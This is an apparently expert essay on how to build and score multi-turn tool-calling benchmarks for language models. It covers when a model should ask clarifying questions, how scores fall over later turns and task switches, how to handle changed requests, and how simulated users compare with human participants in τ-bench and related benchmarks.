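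BFCL's averages have the same problem. Hwang and colleagues ran nine open models on 160 of its multi-turn conversations, 40 from each of the four groups. The best, Gemma 4 26B, completed 56.6%, or about 91, but the total doesn't show how many of these had a missing parameter or a missing function. Anyone who uses BFCL to test this decision should publish the results for those two groups alongside those for the base group.

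A simpler approach is to label each request by whether it needs a call. EvalScope's *Evaluating in the Wild*, a guide to testing models on a developer's own data, uses a field called `should_call_tool` for this and advises developers to include requests that need no call, such as a greeting. This takes little work and measures both unneeded calls and missed ones. But it doesn't distinguish a clarifying question from any other reply. If "Book me a trip to Shanghai" is labelled as needing no call because it lacks details, "You're welcome" would count as correct, even though the model should have asked for those details.

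*MACRO bench*, a dataset of user requests, gives each request a list of expected clarifications. The list is empty for "How's the weather in Shanghai?" and has up to 11 entries for other requests. Each entry is something the model should ask about, and an empty list means that no question is needed. The dataset also lists milestones for each request, on the user's side and in the system. For the Shanghai question, the user should receive the weather and the system should have called the weather tool. A grader can therefore use the same file to check both the model's questions and the outcome.

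### Grading a question

A grader for clarification needs to check whether a question was necessary, whether the model asked about the right detail, and whether it finished the task after the user answered. In these examples, the user asks about the weather in Shanghai and then writes, "Book me a trip there."

| What the model does | Necessary? | Right detail? | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the user wants to leave, then books for Friday as told | Yes | Yes | Yes |
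| Asks when the user wants to leave, then books for today | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks how many stars the hotel should have, then books for today | Yes | No | No |
| Asks for "more details", then books for Friday after the user supplies the date | Yes | Only vaguely | Yes |
| Asks which city, although the user has just named it | Yes | No | Not yet |

The reference answer should list the missing details, here only the departure date, and a person or a language model can judge whether the question asks for them. The grader shouldn't require exact wording, because "When are you off?" is as good as "What is your departure date?" The builder should decide in advance how to treat extra questions. A model can reasonably ask for the date and the hotel class in one message. If it splits them across two, the user has to wait twice, and the benchmark could record the additional turn without failing the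 task.

The user's answer should depend on the question. If the model asks about the hotel, the user should answer about the hotel and not mention Friday. A benchmark with prewritten answers can do this by storing one answer for each detail the model might ask about and giving a neutral "I don't mind" for everything else.

Vague clarifying questions are harder to score. Asking "Could you give me more details?" is better than guessing, but the user may not know which details the tool needs. A benchmark builder could have the simulated user reply "Such as?" and then check whether the model names the missing detail, for example the date.

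Each of the three judgements gets a separate score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that need a question and 300 that don't. A model asks a question in 80 of the 100, asks about the right detail in 70 of those, and finishes 60 of those 70. It also asks an unnecessary question in 30 of the other 300.

- It asked for what it needed in 70 of 100 tasks, or 70%.
- It finished 60 of those 70, or 86%.
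- It asked unnecessarily in 30 of 300 tasks, or 10%.
- Of the 110 tasks in which it asked something, 70 had a useful question, or 64%.

The 64% depends on the mix of tasks. If only 20 tasks in 400 needed a question and the model behaved the same way, it would ask useful questions in 14 tasks and unnecessary ones in 38. Only about a quarter of its questions (14 of 52) would then be useful. Users whose requests are usually complete could find the model tiresome, even though its judgement hadn't changed. A benchmark with equal shares of each task type should therefore report the 70% and the 10%, which carry over to other mixes. The 64% should be recalculated for each service.

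A model may need to ask for confirmation even when the user has supplied every detail. For example, a company's rules may require the model to confirm a booking before it charges the customer. The grader should then accept "Shall I book Friday's train for 80 euros?" as a correct confirmation, not treat it as an unnecessary clarifying question. The rule should appear in the instructions that every tested model receives.

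### When a sensible default is better than a question

Some people would object that a good assistant doesn't ask about everything it is unsure of. If a user who has lived in Beijing for years asks "What's the weather?", showing the weather in Beijing is more helpful than asking for a location. A benchmark that requires a question here would reward models for asking unnecessarily.

The objection is right about cases like this one, and a small calculation shows where it stops being right. Let *p* be the probability that the default is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong default, and *c* the cost of a question to the user. The model should ask when

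*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the default has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a question gives the user one unit of trouble. A wrong city in a weather report causes about two units, because the user has to notice the error and correct it. The expected trouble from using the default is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, less than that of asking, so the model should show the weather. A train ticket for the wrong day might cause 100 units of trouble, including fees. The expected trouble is then 20 units, so the model should ask, even though the default is no more likely to be wrong.

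A benchmark builder can't measure *p* and *L* precisely for every user, but can sort the cases into three groups. In the first, the model needs to ask because a wrong guess would cost money, send a message to the wrong person or delete something. In the second, it doesn't need to ask because the value is in the conversation, a tool can supply it, or the function description states a default. In the remaining cases, the grader should accept either a question or a reasonable default that the model discloses, such as "It's sunny in Beijing. Let me know if you meant somewhere else." It should fail a model that silently picks a city it has no reason to choose.

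Whether the model should ask for a parameter doesn't depend only on whether the function marks it as required. `get_weather` requires a location, but a location from the user's profile may be good enough. A function for sending money might have an optional currency field, but a wrong currency could be expensive. The two Tencent benchmarks define missing information by the required fields and the rule about inference. This makes their tasks easier to write consistently but doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

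Developers also differ in how often they want a model to ask for missing details. A voice assistant for drivers should probably ask less than a system for ordering medicines. A benchmark builder can test whether a model adapts by running the same borderline request under two sets of instructions, one to ask whenever a detail is missing and the other to make reasonable assumptions and state them. The correct response differs between the two runs, so a model that always asks or always guesses can't pass both.

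## Dependence on earlier turns and changes of task type

A task late in a session can be harder than the same task on its own for two reasons. The user may rely on something said earlier, which the model has to find before acting. The task may also need a different kind of response from the previous one, as when the user says thank you after several tool calls. Both situations are common in the two Tencent benchmarks, where scores fall steeply from the first task to the last, but it is unclear how much each contributes to the fall.

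### Three ways of relying on the conversation

Suppose a session begins, "I have a conference in Shanghai next week. What's the weather like there today?" Later, the user wants to book the trip. The request can rely on the earlier message in three ways:

| Kind of dependence | The later message | What the model must find |
|---|---|---|
| Partial information | "Book me a trip for Friday", in the next turn | The destination, which the message omits |
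| Reference | "Book me a trip there for Friday", in the next turn | The meaning of "there" |
| Long-range dependence | "Book my conference trip for Friday", four turns later | The destination, from the start of the session |

In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues distinguish three forms of omitted information. They count a dependence as long-range if the information appeared more than two turns earlier.

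The categories overlap. "How about Shanghai?" counts as a reference because it is an ellipsis (it leaves out words that the context supplies), but it also gives only one of the two values that `get_weather` requires. "There" can refer to a city from the previous turn or from five turns back. A builder should label each task for both distance and wording, because long-range dependence describes how far back the needed information is, while the other two categories describe how the request is worded.

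A later task can also depend on what the model has already done. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail conversation in which a customer wanted a new delivery address and different items. One model changed the items first, which altered the order's status and blocked the change of address. The conversation contained every value the model needed, so a benchmark that tracks only missing information would not count this as a dependence.

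### Are distant details harder to find?

In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues used similar categories, called implicit understanding, ellipsis and long-term memory. The table gives accuracy for four of the 15 models, all from 2024.

| Model | Implicit | Ellipsis | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 57.31% | 54.17% | 43.58% |
| GPT-4o | 42.69% | 52.92% | 34.64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.99% | 42.08% | 31.84% |
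| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.11% | 47.08% | 28.49% |

Long-term tasks had the lowest accuracy for 14 of the 15 models. Yu and colleagues rank ellipsis as the next hardest, but seven models did better on ellipsis than on implicit tasks.

The percentages are consistent with 349 implicit, 240 ellipsis and 179 long-term tasks. These add up to 768, the number of second, third and fourth tasks in 256 four-task sessions, so the results probably come from the four-task group alone. With these task counts, the gap of almost 14 points between o1's implicit and long-term scores is too large to be due to chance.

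Yu and colleagues found similar results on WildToolBench, where no model exceeded 50% on long-range tasks and most scored between 30% and 45%. Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1 did especially well on partial-information tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on reference tasks.

However, long-range tasks all come late in the session, where accuracy is generally low, so distance may not be what makes them hard. Only one of the 57 models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, exceeded 50% on fourth tasks of all kinds, and by less than half a percentage point. The long-range scores are about what one would expect from any set of late tasks.

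A builder can separate the two by keeping the request in the same turn and moving the information it depends on. In a six-turn session, the user could mention the Shanghai conference in the first, third or fifth turn and ask for the booking in the sixth. The rest of the text should stay the same, and the conversation should mention no other trip, because that would make the request ambiguous. If accuracy is the same for all three versions, distance isn't the problem.

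### Accuracy by position

The table shows how accuracy changes over a WildToolBench session.

| Model | First task | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.13% | 63.67% | 51.95% | 50.39% |
| o1 | 69.53% | 60.94% | 55.86% | 48.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.09% | 57.81% | 52.73% | 44.53% |
| GPT-5 | 62.11% | 50.00% | 45.31% | 39.06% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.39% | 53.91% | 41.02% | 40.23% |
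| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 26.17% | 26.17% | 26.56% | 24.61% |

Hammer2.1-1.5B, in the last row, passes almost nothing except chat, and its accuracy is about 25% at every position. This suggests that chat makes up about a quarter of the tasks at each position, and that the other models' scores fall for some reason other than easy chat tasks coming first.

Across the 16 models in the main results, average accuracy falls from 69% on the first task to 55% on the second, 47% on the third and 42% on the fourth. About half of the total drop comes between the first task and the second. The second task is the first that can depend on earlier context and the first that can differ in type from the task before it, and these averages can't show which matters more.

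Newer models also score lower on conversations than on single requests. Hu and colleagues list GPT-5.5's BFCL scores as between 88.5% and 91.5% in three single-turn categories but 60% on the base conversations. A conversation counts as correct only if every turn is right, and BFCL's conversations average a little under four turns, so 60% corresponds to about 87% per turn. That is close to GPT-5.5's single-turn scores, so the gap doesn't show that later turns are harder.

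### The fall with more transitions

Yu and colleagues also grouped WildToolBench results by the number of transitions. Accuracy fell as the number rose, in some cases by as much as 30 points. They suggest that this is because conversations with more transitions often contain harder requests, and because models tend to repeat what they did before. A model would therefore tend to call a tool again after calling one, or to make more parallel calls after making some.

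Before asking which cause is right, it is worth checking how much evidence there is for the fall itself. If each sequence of four types occurs once, the number of sessions with *k* transitions is

4 × C(3, *k*) × 3^*k*

There are 4 choices for the first type, C(3, *k*) ways to choose which of the three boundaries between tasks have a transition, and 3 new types to choose from at each transition. The product, 4 × C(3, *k*) × 3<sup>*k*</sup>, gives the counts listed earlier, from 4 sessions with no transition to 108 with three.

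The description of the analysis does not make clear whether Yu and colleagues counted all the transitions in each session or only those that had occurred by the time of each task.

| Transitions | Counted over the whole session | Counted up to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 sessions, 16 tasks | 340 tasks, 256 of them first tasks |
| 1 | 36 sessions, 144 tasks | 324 tasks |
| 2 | 108 sessions, 432 tasks | 252 tasks |
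| 3 | 108 sessions, 432 tasks | 108 tasks, all of them fourth tasks |

If the scores cover whole sessions, each group has equal numbers of first, second, third and fourth tasks, so position can't explain the fall. But the baseline without transitions comes from four sessions, so a single task moves it by more than six points. An unusually easy subject in one of these sessions could account for much of a 30-point difference. Comparing sessions with one transition to sessions with three would be safer, because the margin of error for that difference is about ±9 points.

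If transitions were counted up to each task, the baseline of tasks with no transitions is large but consists mostly of first tasks, while the group with three transitions contains only fourth tasks. The result would then largely repeat the fall in accuracy by position. For example, if DeepSeek-V3's accuracy depended only on position and not on changes of type, it would still score 69% on tasks with no transitions and 40% on tasks with three, a fall of 29 points.

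The published figure of 30 points shouldn't be read as the effect of switching task types. Switching may well lower performance, but comparing these groups can't show by how much.

### Do models repeat their earlier behaviour?

Yu and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that models repeat themselves. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

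Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the conversation. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still got worse when it contained errors.

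The experiment is well designed and shows that mistakes lead to more mistakes. But every turn required the same kind of response, so it doesn't show whether earlier tool calls make a model more likely to call tools later.

The histories in the Tencent benchmarks are also correct. In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues supply the model with recorded tool results and assistant replies during the test. WildToolBench probably works the same way, because its sessions also come with reference calls and results, and the later user messages make sense only after the recorded replies. If so, a model that fails the first task doesn't see its own mistake when it reaches the second. It is like the models given a correct history in the running-total experiment, where self-conditioning on errors could not occur.

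A comparison within WildToolBench gives another reason to doubt that self-conditioning causes the fall in accuracy at later positions. Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. WildToolBench includes the same four sizes of Qwen3, with and without thinking. If self-conditioning caused the fall, thinking should reduce it.

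| Qwen3 model | Fall from first to fourth task, without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30 points | 25 points |
| 8B | 27 points | 33 points |
| 14B | 30 points | 31 points |
| 32B | 29 points | 24 points |
| Average | 29 points | 28 points |

The fall is almost the same size, so most of the extra difficulty these models have with later tasks does not come from the effect that Sinha and colleagues measured.

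*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) comes closer to the claim. It describes agents that imitate their own earlier responses as if they were worked examples. In identical situations, agents with a longer history did this more than agents with a shorter one. Training the agents to prefer less imitative responses improved their performance across eight simulated environments and a research task. The problem it addresses is that an agent stops exploring and keeps trying similar actions, which is at least repetition of behaviour and not only of errors.

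*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models also hold on to earlier reasoning when a user gives new instructions. GPT-4o rated how strongly each final answer followed the previous response, and most ratings were "strong". The distribution of ratings was statistically indistinguishable for good and bad earlier responses, so even a correct history could mislead a model in the Tencent benchmarks. But the ratings concern the content of answers, and a model can drop its earlier reasoning and still make an unnecessary tool call.

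The proposed cause is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't test it for changes between calling, asking and replying. Yu and colleagues also suggest that the long conversation dilutes the model's attention to the current task. If so, the model should make more mistakes of every kind after any long history. If the model is instead repeating itself, it should make more unnecessary calls after tool calls than after chat.

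If the benchmark covers every sequence, 192 of its chat tasks come after another task, 48 after each of the four types. Anyone can quickly count the unnecessary calls in each group from the released transcripts. A large difference between the groups would be a first indication of repetition, but not proof, because the groups contain different chat tasks.

### A controlled test of switching

A better test gives the model the same final task after different histories. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) did this for tasks without tools in *LLM Task Interference*. They put six examples of one task, with correct answers, into the conversation and then asked a question from a different task. As a baseline, they asked the same question with no history. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from this baseline on multiple-choice algebra questions.

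| Six earlier examples of | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | +0.3% | +32.9% |
| Summarising news | −7.6% | −22.6% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | −9.2% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −7.6% | −8.5% |

These models are old and some of the changes are uncertain, but the pattern is useful for designing a test. A switch that hurt one model helped another. When the final task was judging film reviews, most changes were within about 3%. Gupta and colleagues found no correlation between the length of the earlier responses and how much a switch hurt performance, and the difference between the tasks correlated only weakly with it. An average over all switches would hide most of these differences, so a tester should report each pair of task types separately.

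For tool calling, the histories can differ in type while everything the final task needs stays the same. Suppose every session opens with "I'm going to a conference in Shanghai on Friday", and the same message continues with one of these requests:

- "What's the weather in Oslo today?" (single call)
- "What's the weather in Oslo and Madrid today?" (several calls)
- "What's the weather in Springfield today?" (clarification, since the model has to ask which one)
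- "Why do people talk about the weather so much?" (chat)

The conversation then contains the correct response, and the user writes, "Please book my conference trip." In all four versions, the model should call `book_trip` for Shanghai on Friday. The destination and date are in the same message each time, so missing information can't explain a difference in accuracy.

The builder needs final tasks of the other types too. Leaving out "on Friday" turns the booking into a clarification task. "Please book my conference trip, and tell me today's weather there" needs several calls, and "Thanks, that's all for now" is chat. With four types of history and four types of final task, the results fill a 4-by-4 table. If models repeat themselves, they should make these mistakes:

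| Previous task | Single call now | Several calls now | Clarification now | Chat now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | No switch | Stops after one call | Guesses the date and books | Makes an unnecessary call |
| Several calls | Adds unnecessary calls | No switch | Guesses the date and makes several calls | Makes unnecessary calls |
| Clarification | Asks for a known detail | Asks for a known detail | No switch | Asks a needless question |
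| Chat | Replies without booking | Replies without any calls | Replies without asking | No switch |

Each cell should contain two numbers, the accuracy and the share of responses with the predicted mistake. The second number shows whether repetition is the cause. For example, a model might make an unnecessary call in 5% of chat tasks that follow chat and 20% of those that follow a single call, which would suggest repetition. If the rate were about 15% whatever the previous task, the model would have a general tendency to call tools unnecessarily.

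After Hu and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 to handle service conversations, four of the models lost 6 to 13 points of accuracy on simple live requests in BFCL. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to gather information even when one immediate call was enough.

The table also needs a baseline without a previous task, in which the user gives the conference details and asks for the booking in one message. Suppose a model gets 80% of single calls right in the baseline, 88% after another single call and 79% after chat. The model did only one point worse after chat than in the baseline. The other eight points of the gap between the last two figures arise because the earlier call gave it an example to follow, and without the baseline they could be wrongly attributed to switching. Mistral-7B's gain of a third after six algebra examples shows how large this benefit can be.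 Models may get the same benefit in WildToolBench's four sessions without transitions.

The test should also control for length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of models that keep a running count, compares its inserted text with an irrelevant block at least as long. A tool-calling test can do the same by adding an irrelevant paragraph about the conference venue to the baseline. The paragraph should go in the user's message, because an assistant reply to it would count as chat. The clarification history also has an extra turn, in which the user says which Springfield they mean, so the tester should extend each of the other histories with a short exchange of its own type.

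Running 100 final tasks of each type with four histories and two baselines takes 2,400 runs. Reusing the same final tasks across histories makes the comparisons more precise because some tasks are hard after any history. Suppose a model is tested on 100 tasks, and changing the history makes it fail 15 it had passed and pass 5 it had failed. Its score falls by 10 points, with a margin of error of about ±9. If each history had a separate set of 100 tasks, the margin would be about ±14 for a model that gets half of them right.

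A single earlier task may be too weak to have an effect, so the tester can repeat part of the test with three earlier tasks of the same type. If the model imitates its history, the predicted mistakes should become more common, and the matching baseline shows how much of the increase comes from the longer history. The tester can also run the final task in two wordings, "Please book my conference trip" and "Please book a trip to Shanghai for Friday". If the history affects only the first, the model has trouble finding the trip details rather than switching task types.

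### Users who change or withdraw a request

Users also correct or change what they have said. HammerBench tests corrections made before a tool call and changes made after one. Wang and colleagues compare each group with the same conversations without the correction or change. The figures are the average share of turns a model completed before its first error.

| Model | Without → with a correction before the call | Without → with a change after the call |
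|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% → 68.7% | 68.5% → 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.7% → 72.5% | 72.0% → 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% → 60.3% | 63.2% → 57.4% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 53.9% → 49.8% | 54.8% → 43.9% |
| xLAM-7B | 39.0% → 34.4% | 39.1% → 29.1% |

Corrections before the call made little difference to the three larger models, but changes after the call lowered every score. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model treats the request as finished once the call has run and ignores the earlier details.

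Part of this fall comes from the scoring method. A change after the call adds a turn to the end of the conversation. Suppose a conversation has four turns and the model makes its first error in the third, so it has completed two turns of four, or 50%. With a fifth turn, its score falls to two of five, or 40%, although it made the error before the user changed anything. A fairer measure would include only the conversations in which the model was right up to the change, and report how often it handled the change correctly.

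A change after a lookup is simple, because the model can run the lookup again. A change after an action may not be. If the assistant has booked Friday's trip and the user writes, "Make it Saturday", a second call to `book_trip` would leave the user with two trips. A benchmark needs examples of both, along with requests that the user drops or returns to later:

| What the user does | Example | Correct response |
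|---|---|---|
| Corrects a detail before the call | "Friday. Sorry, I meant Saturday." | Book Saturday only |
| Changes a lookup | "How about Shanghai?" | Look up the new city |
| Changes a completed action | "Make it Saturday", after the booking for Friday | Explain that the assistant can't cancel Friday's trip, and ask before booking another |
| Withdraws the request | "Forget the trip. What's the weather there today?" | Look up Shanghai's weather and book nothing |
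| Returns to it later | "Let's book that trip after all, for Friday." | Book Shanghai for Friday |

When the user withdraws the request for a trip, the model must not book it, but it must still use that request to work out which city "there" refers to. A model that ignored the request entirely would have to ask for the city again.

Users can also withdraw part of a request. In an example that Hu and colleagues based on τ²-bench, a customer asks to exchange a bottle for a larger one and a lamp for a dimmer one, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software accepts an exchange of the lamp alone or of both items, so a grader that checks only whether calls run without errors would pass either. The reference answer must follow the customer's latest confirmation and list the bottle exchange as a forbidden action. Otherwise, a model could exchange both items and still pass.

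## Choosing between scripted and simulated users

A customer who confirms only the lamp is responding to something the model offered. To test this, the benchmark's builder has to supply the customer's messages, either in advance or while the test runs.

Testers commonly run multi-turn conversations in one of three ways. With a *fixed script*, the tester sends prewritten user messages in order and keeps the tested model's own calls and replies in the conversation, as in BFCL's multi-turn tasks. With an *inserted history*, the tester grades each turn as a separate case, preceded by a correct version of the earlier conversation, as in Multi-Mission Tool Bench. With a *simulated user*, a second language model reads the conversation and writes the next user message.

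Scripted and simulated users differ most when the tested model does something the builder didn't plan for. Suppose a user wants to leave on Friday and writes, "Book me a trip there."

| Method | The model asks, "Which station are you leaving from?" | The model books for today without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The next message is "Friday", which doesn't answer the question | The next message is still "Friday", so the model may book a second trip |
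| Inserted history | The grader marks the question right or wrong, and the next case starts as if the model had asked for the date | The task fails, and the next case starts without the wrong booking |
| Simulated user | The user names a station or says that any will do | The user can object, and the wrong booking affects the rest of the session |

A fixed script can test clarification only if the model asks a question the benchmark's builder foresaw. It works better for transitions, since "Thanks, that's perfect" fits after most replies. Changed requests are risky to script, because "Make it Saturday" makes no sense if the model hasn't booked anything.

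An inserted history suits both transitions and changed requests, because every model gets the same conversation up to the turn being tested. It can also test whether the model asks the right question, but not how it handles the answer to a different question or whether it recovers from its own mistakes. Accuracy on later tasks is probably higher than in a live conversation, where the model's earlier mistakes stay in the history. Session accuracy is less affected, because it counts only sessions without mistakes, in which a live history would have been much the same as the inserted one.

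A simulated user can take part in all of these cases but gives the builder less control. It might make two requests at once, or give the date that the model was supposed to ask for.

### Three benchmarks with simulated users

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customer. It can't see the tested model's tool calls, and it decides when the conversation is over. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and the tested model may take up to 30 actions in each. Yao and colleagues refined every instruction by running the task, reading the transcript and removing ambiguities until only one final database was possible. The reward is

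*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

where the factors, each 0 or 1, are the results of the database check and the search of the model's messages.

The company's written rules matter more in the airline domain than in retail. When Yao and colleagues removed them from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The retail rules are closer to common sense. The reward also misses some violations, since a model that returns an item without the required confirmation can still pass.

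*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated telecom customer a mock phone. The customer can check the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode, while the tested model can change the customer's account. A program builds each task from small faults. Every fault comes with functions that create it, functions that repair it, and checks that the repair worked. The program confirms that the full set of repairs solves the task and that no partial set does. It produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

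This design also allows a test without a user. Barres and colleagues gave the tested model a written description of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher than when they had to guide a customer. The same comparison would help any builder tell whether a model fails at the work or at the conversation.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, grade the course of the conversation as well as its result. Each of their 1,032 scenarios has *milestones*, events that must occur, and most of those that lack a necessary tool have *minefields*, events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are switching the service on, looking up the contact, calling the messaging tool, and having the right message in the database.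 The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the third. The score is

score = *M*₊ × 1(*M*₋ = 0)

where *M*₊ is the average match with the milestones, from 0 to 1, and the second factor is 0 if the model hits a minefield. In a scenario without a clock, for example, any call that calculates the time until a date is a minefield, because the model must have invented today's date.

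Scores on the two customer-service benchmarks have risen quickly. This table combines results from Yao et al. and Barres et al. with the scores Hu et al. list for two models from late 2025.

| Model | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | 35% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | – | – | 74% | 56% | 34% |
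| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 63% | 82% | 83% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |

The two benchmarks' retail and airline scores aren't interchangeable. Barres and colleagues checked the old tasks and software for errors before reusing them, which may explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's 16-point gain on airline tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some errors remain, including an answer key that rejects a correct total. Models from 2026 score close to the maximum on telecom tasks. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version from October, GLM-5.2 scored 98.2% on telecom, 89.3% on airline and 81.6% on retail tasks.

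Recent ToolSandbox results are harder to compare with the original ones. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 73.0 out of 100 on the full set of scenarios. In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested nine open models on 207 scenarios they had selected, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 72.6.

### Are simulated users too easy to serve?

Yu and colleagues argue that language models play users too flawlessly, which makes the tasks too easy, and that simulated users also make results unstable. Lu and colleagues object instead to prewritten conversations, because these can't show how a model performs when its own choices determine what happens next. If the model asks a sensible question that the script doesn't cover, it gets no answer and may fail because of the test's design.

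The largest comparison with real people supports the first objection. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task, and then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The tested model, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. This 14-point gap is too large to be luck alone, although the highest of 31 results is partly luck.

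The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite expressions, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. With four models trained to imitate people or play roles, success rates were lower than with human customers, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not to realism.

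An unrealistic style doesn't always distort the score. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured how far success with each simulator differed from success with people. The average difference was 0.096 for GPT-4o, close to the 0.081 between two groups of people, but 0.172 for the newer GPT-5.1. A builder therefore can't assume that a more capable model simulates users better. A better prompt isn't an easy fix either. Instructions based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more human in some respects, but on 50 tasks the difference in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

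A smaller study suggests that simulated users make some tasks easier and others harder. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the tested model. They chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successes in five earlier runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with American participants was 45.2%. On the tasks that had always failed with the simulated customer, the model succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, but on tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

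The first gap is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. A model that can solve a task one time in five will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to dismiss, though it is based on three tasks. Running the simulated customer again on the same 18 tasks would give a fairer comparison.

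The study also shows that there is no single human baseline. GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

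Both studies used paid participants who followed written instructions. Real customers, whose own money is at stake, may be more careful or less patient than these participants. But the simulated customers had the same kind of instructions, so comparing them with the participants is fair even if neither group fully represents real customers.

Scripts have a similar problem. Human editing made WildToolBench's machine-drafted messages more natural, but a scripted user still can't react to what the tested model has just done.

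### Simulator errors and unstable scores

Yu and colleagues' second objection also has support. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the tested model and four different models simulating the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap that large could easily reverse the ranking of two tested models if their developers used different simulators.

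*J-tau* gives a more extreme example in a comparison with the Japanese part of another benchmark, SEATau. On retail tasks, Qwen3.5-397B beat Kimi K3 by 85% to 49% in J-tau, while both scored 69% in SEATau. The simulators have different instructions, and reviewers attributed fewer failures to the simulator in SEATau than in J-tau. But Qwen did better in J-tau, where the simulator failed more often, so the simulator can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the tasks may matter too.

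A script avoids this variation by repeating one version of the conversation, but if that version happens to suit a particular model, that model benefits every time.

Several groups have counted simulator errors. Barres and colleagues had two people read each conversation and sort the errors into *critical* ones, which prevent even a perfect model from completing the task, and harmless ones. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same series, used a similar method. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes 500 workflows in which Qwen3-235B played the user. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so the failures came almost entirely from the simulator.

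| Test | Conversations | What the reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 100 | Critical errors | 13% |
| τ²-bench retail | 50 | Critical errors | 12% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 50 | Critical errors | 6% |
| *τ-Knowledge* | 194 | Critical errors | 2% |
| ToolSandbox | 1,032 in each of four runs | All errors, with GPT-4o as the tested model | 8% |
| *Reliable User Simulation*, ordinary method | 500 | Failed workflows | 27% |
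| *Reliable User Simulation*, improved method | 500 | Failed workflows | 7% |

In the last study, half of the errors with the ordinary method were "goal drift", in which the simulated user skipped a step, did things in the wrong order or gave up on its first choice too soon.

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated customer's tools, which limit what it can do and supply facts it might otherwise make up. The evidence for a lower rate is thin for critical errors, which occurred in three of 50 telecom conversations and six of 50 retail ones. It is stronger for errors of all kinds, which occurred in eight telecom conversations and 20 retail ones.

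Better instructions also reduce a simulated user's errors. Lu and colleagues first gave the simulated user only its goal, and it made things up in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. When they also told it which facts it should and shouldn't know and added example dialogues, the rates fell to 7.0% and 0.8%.

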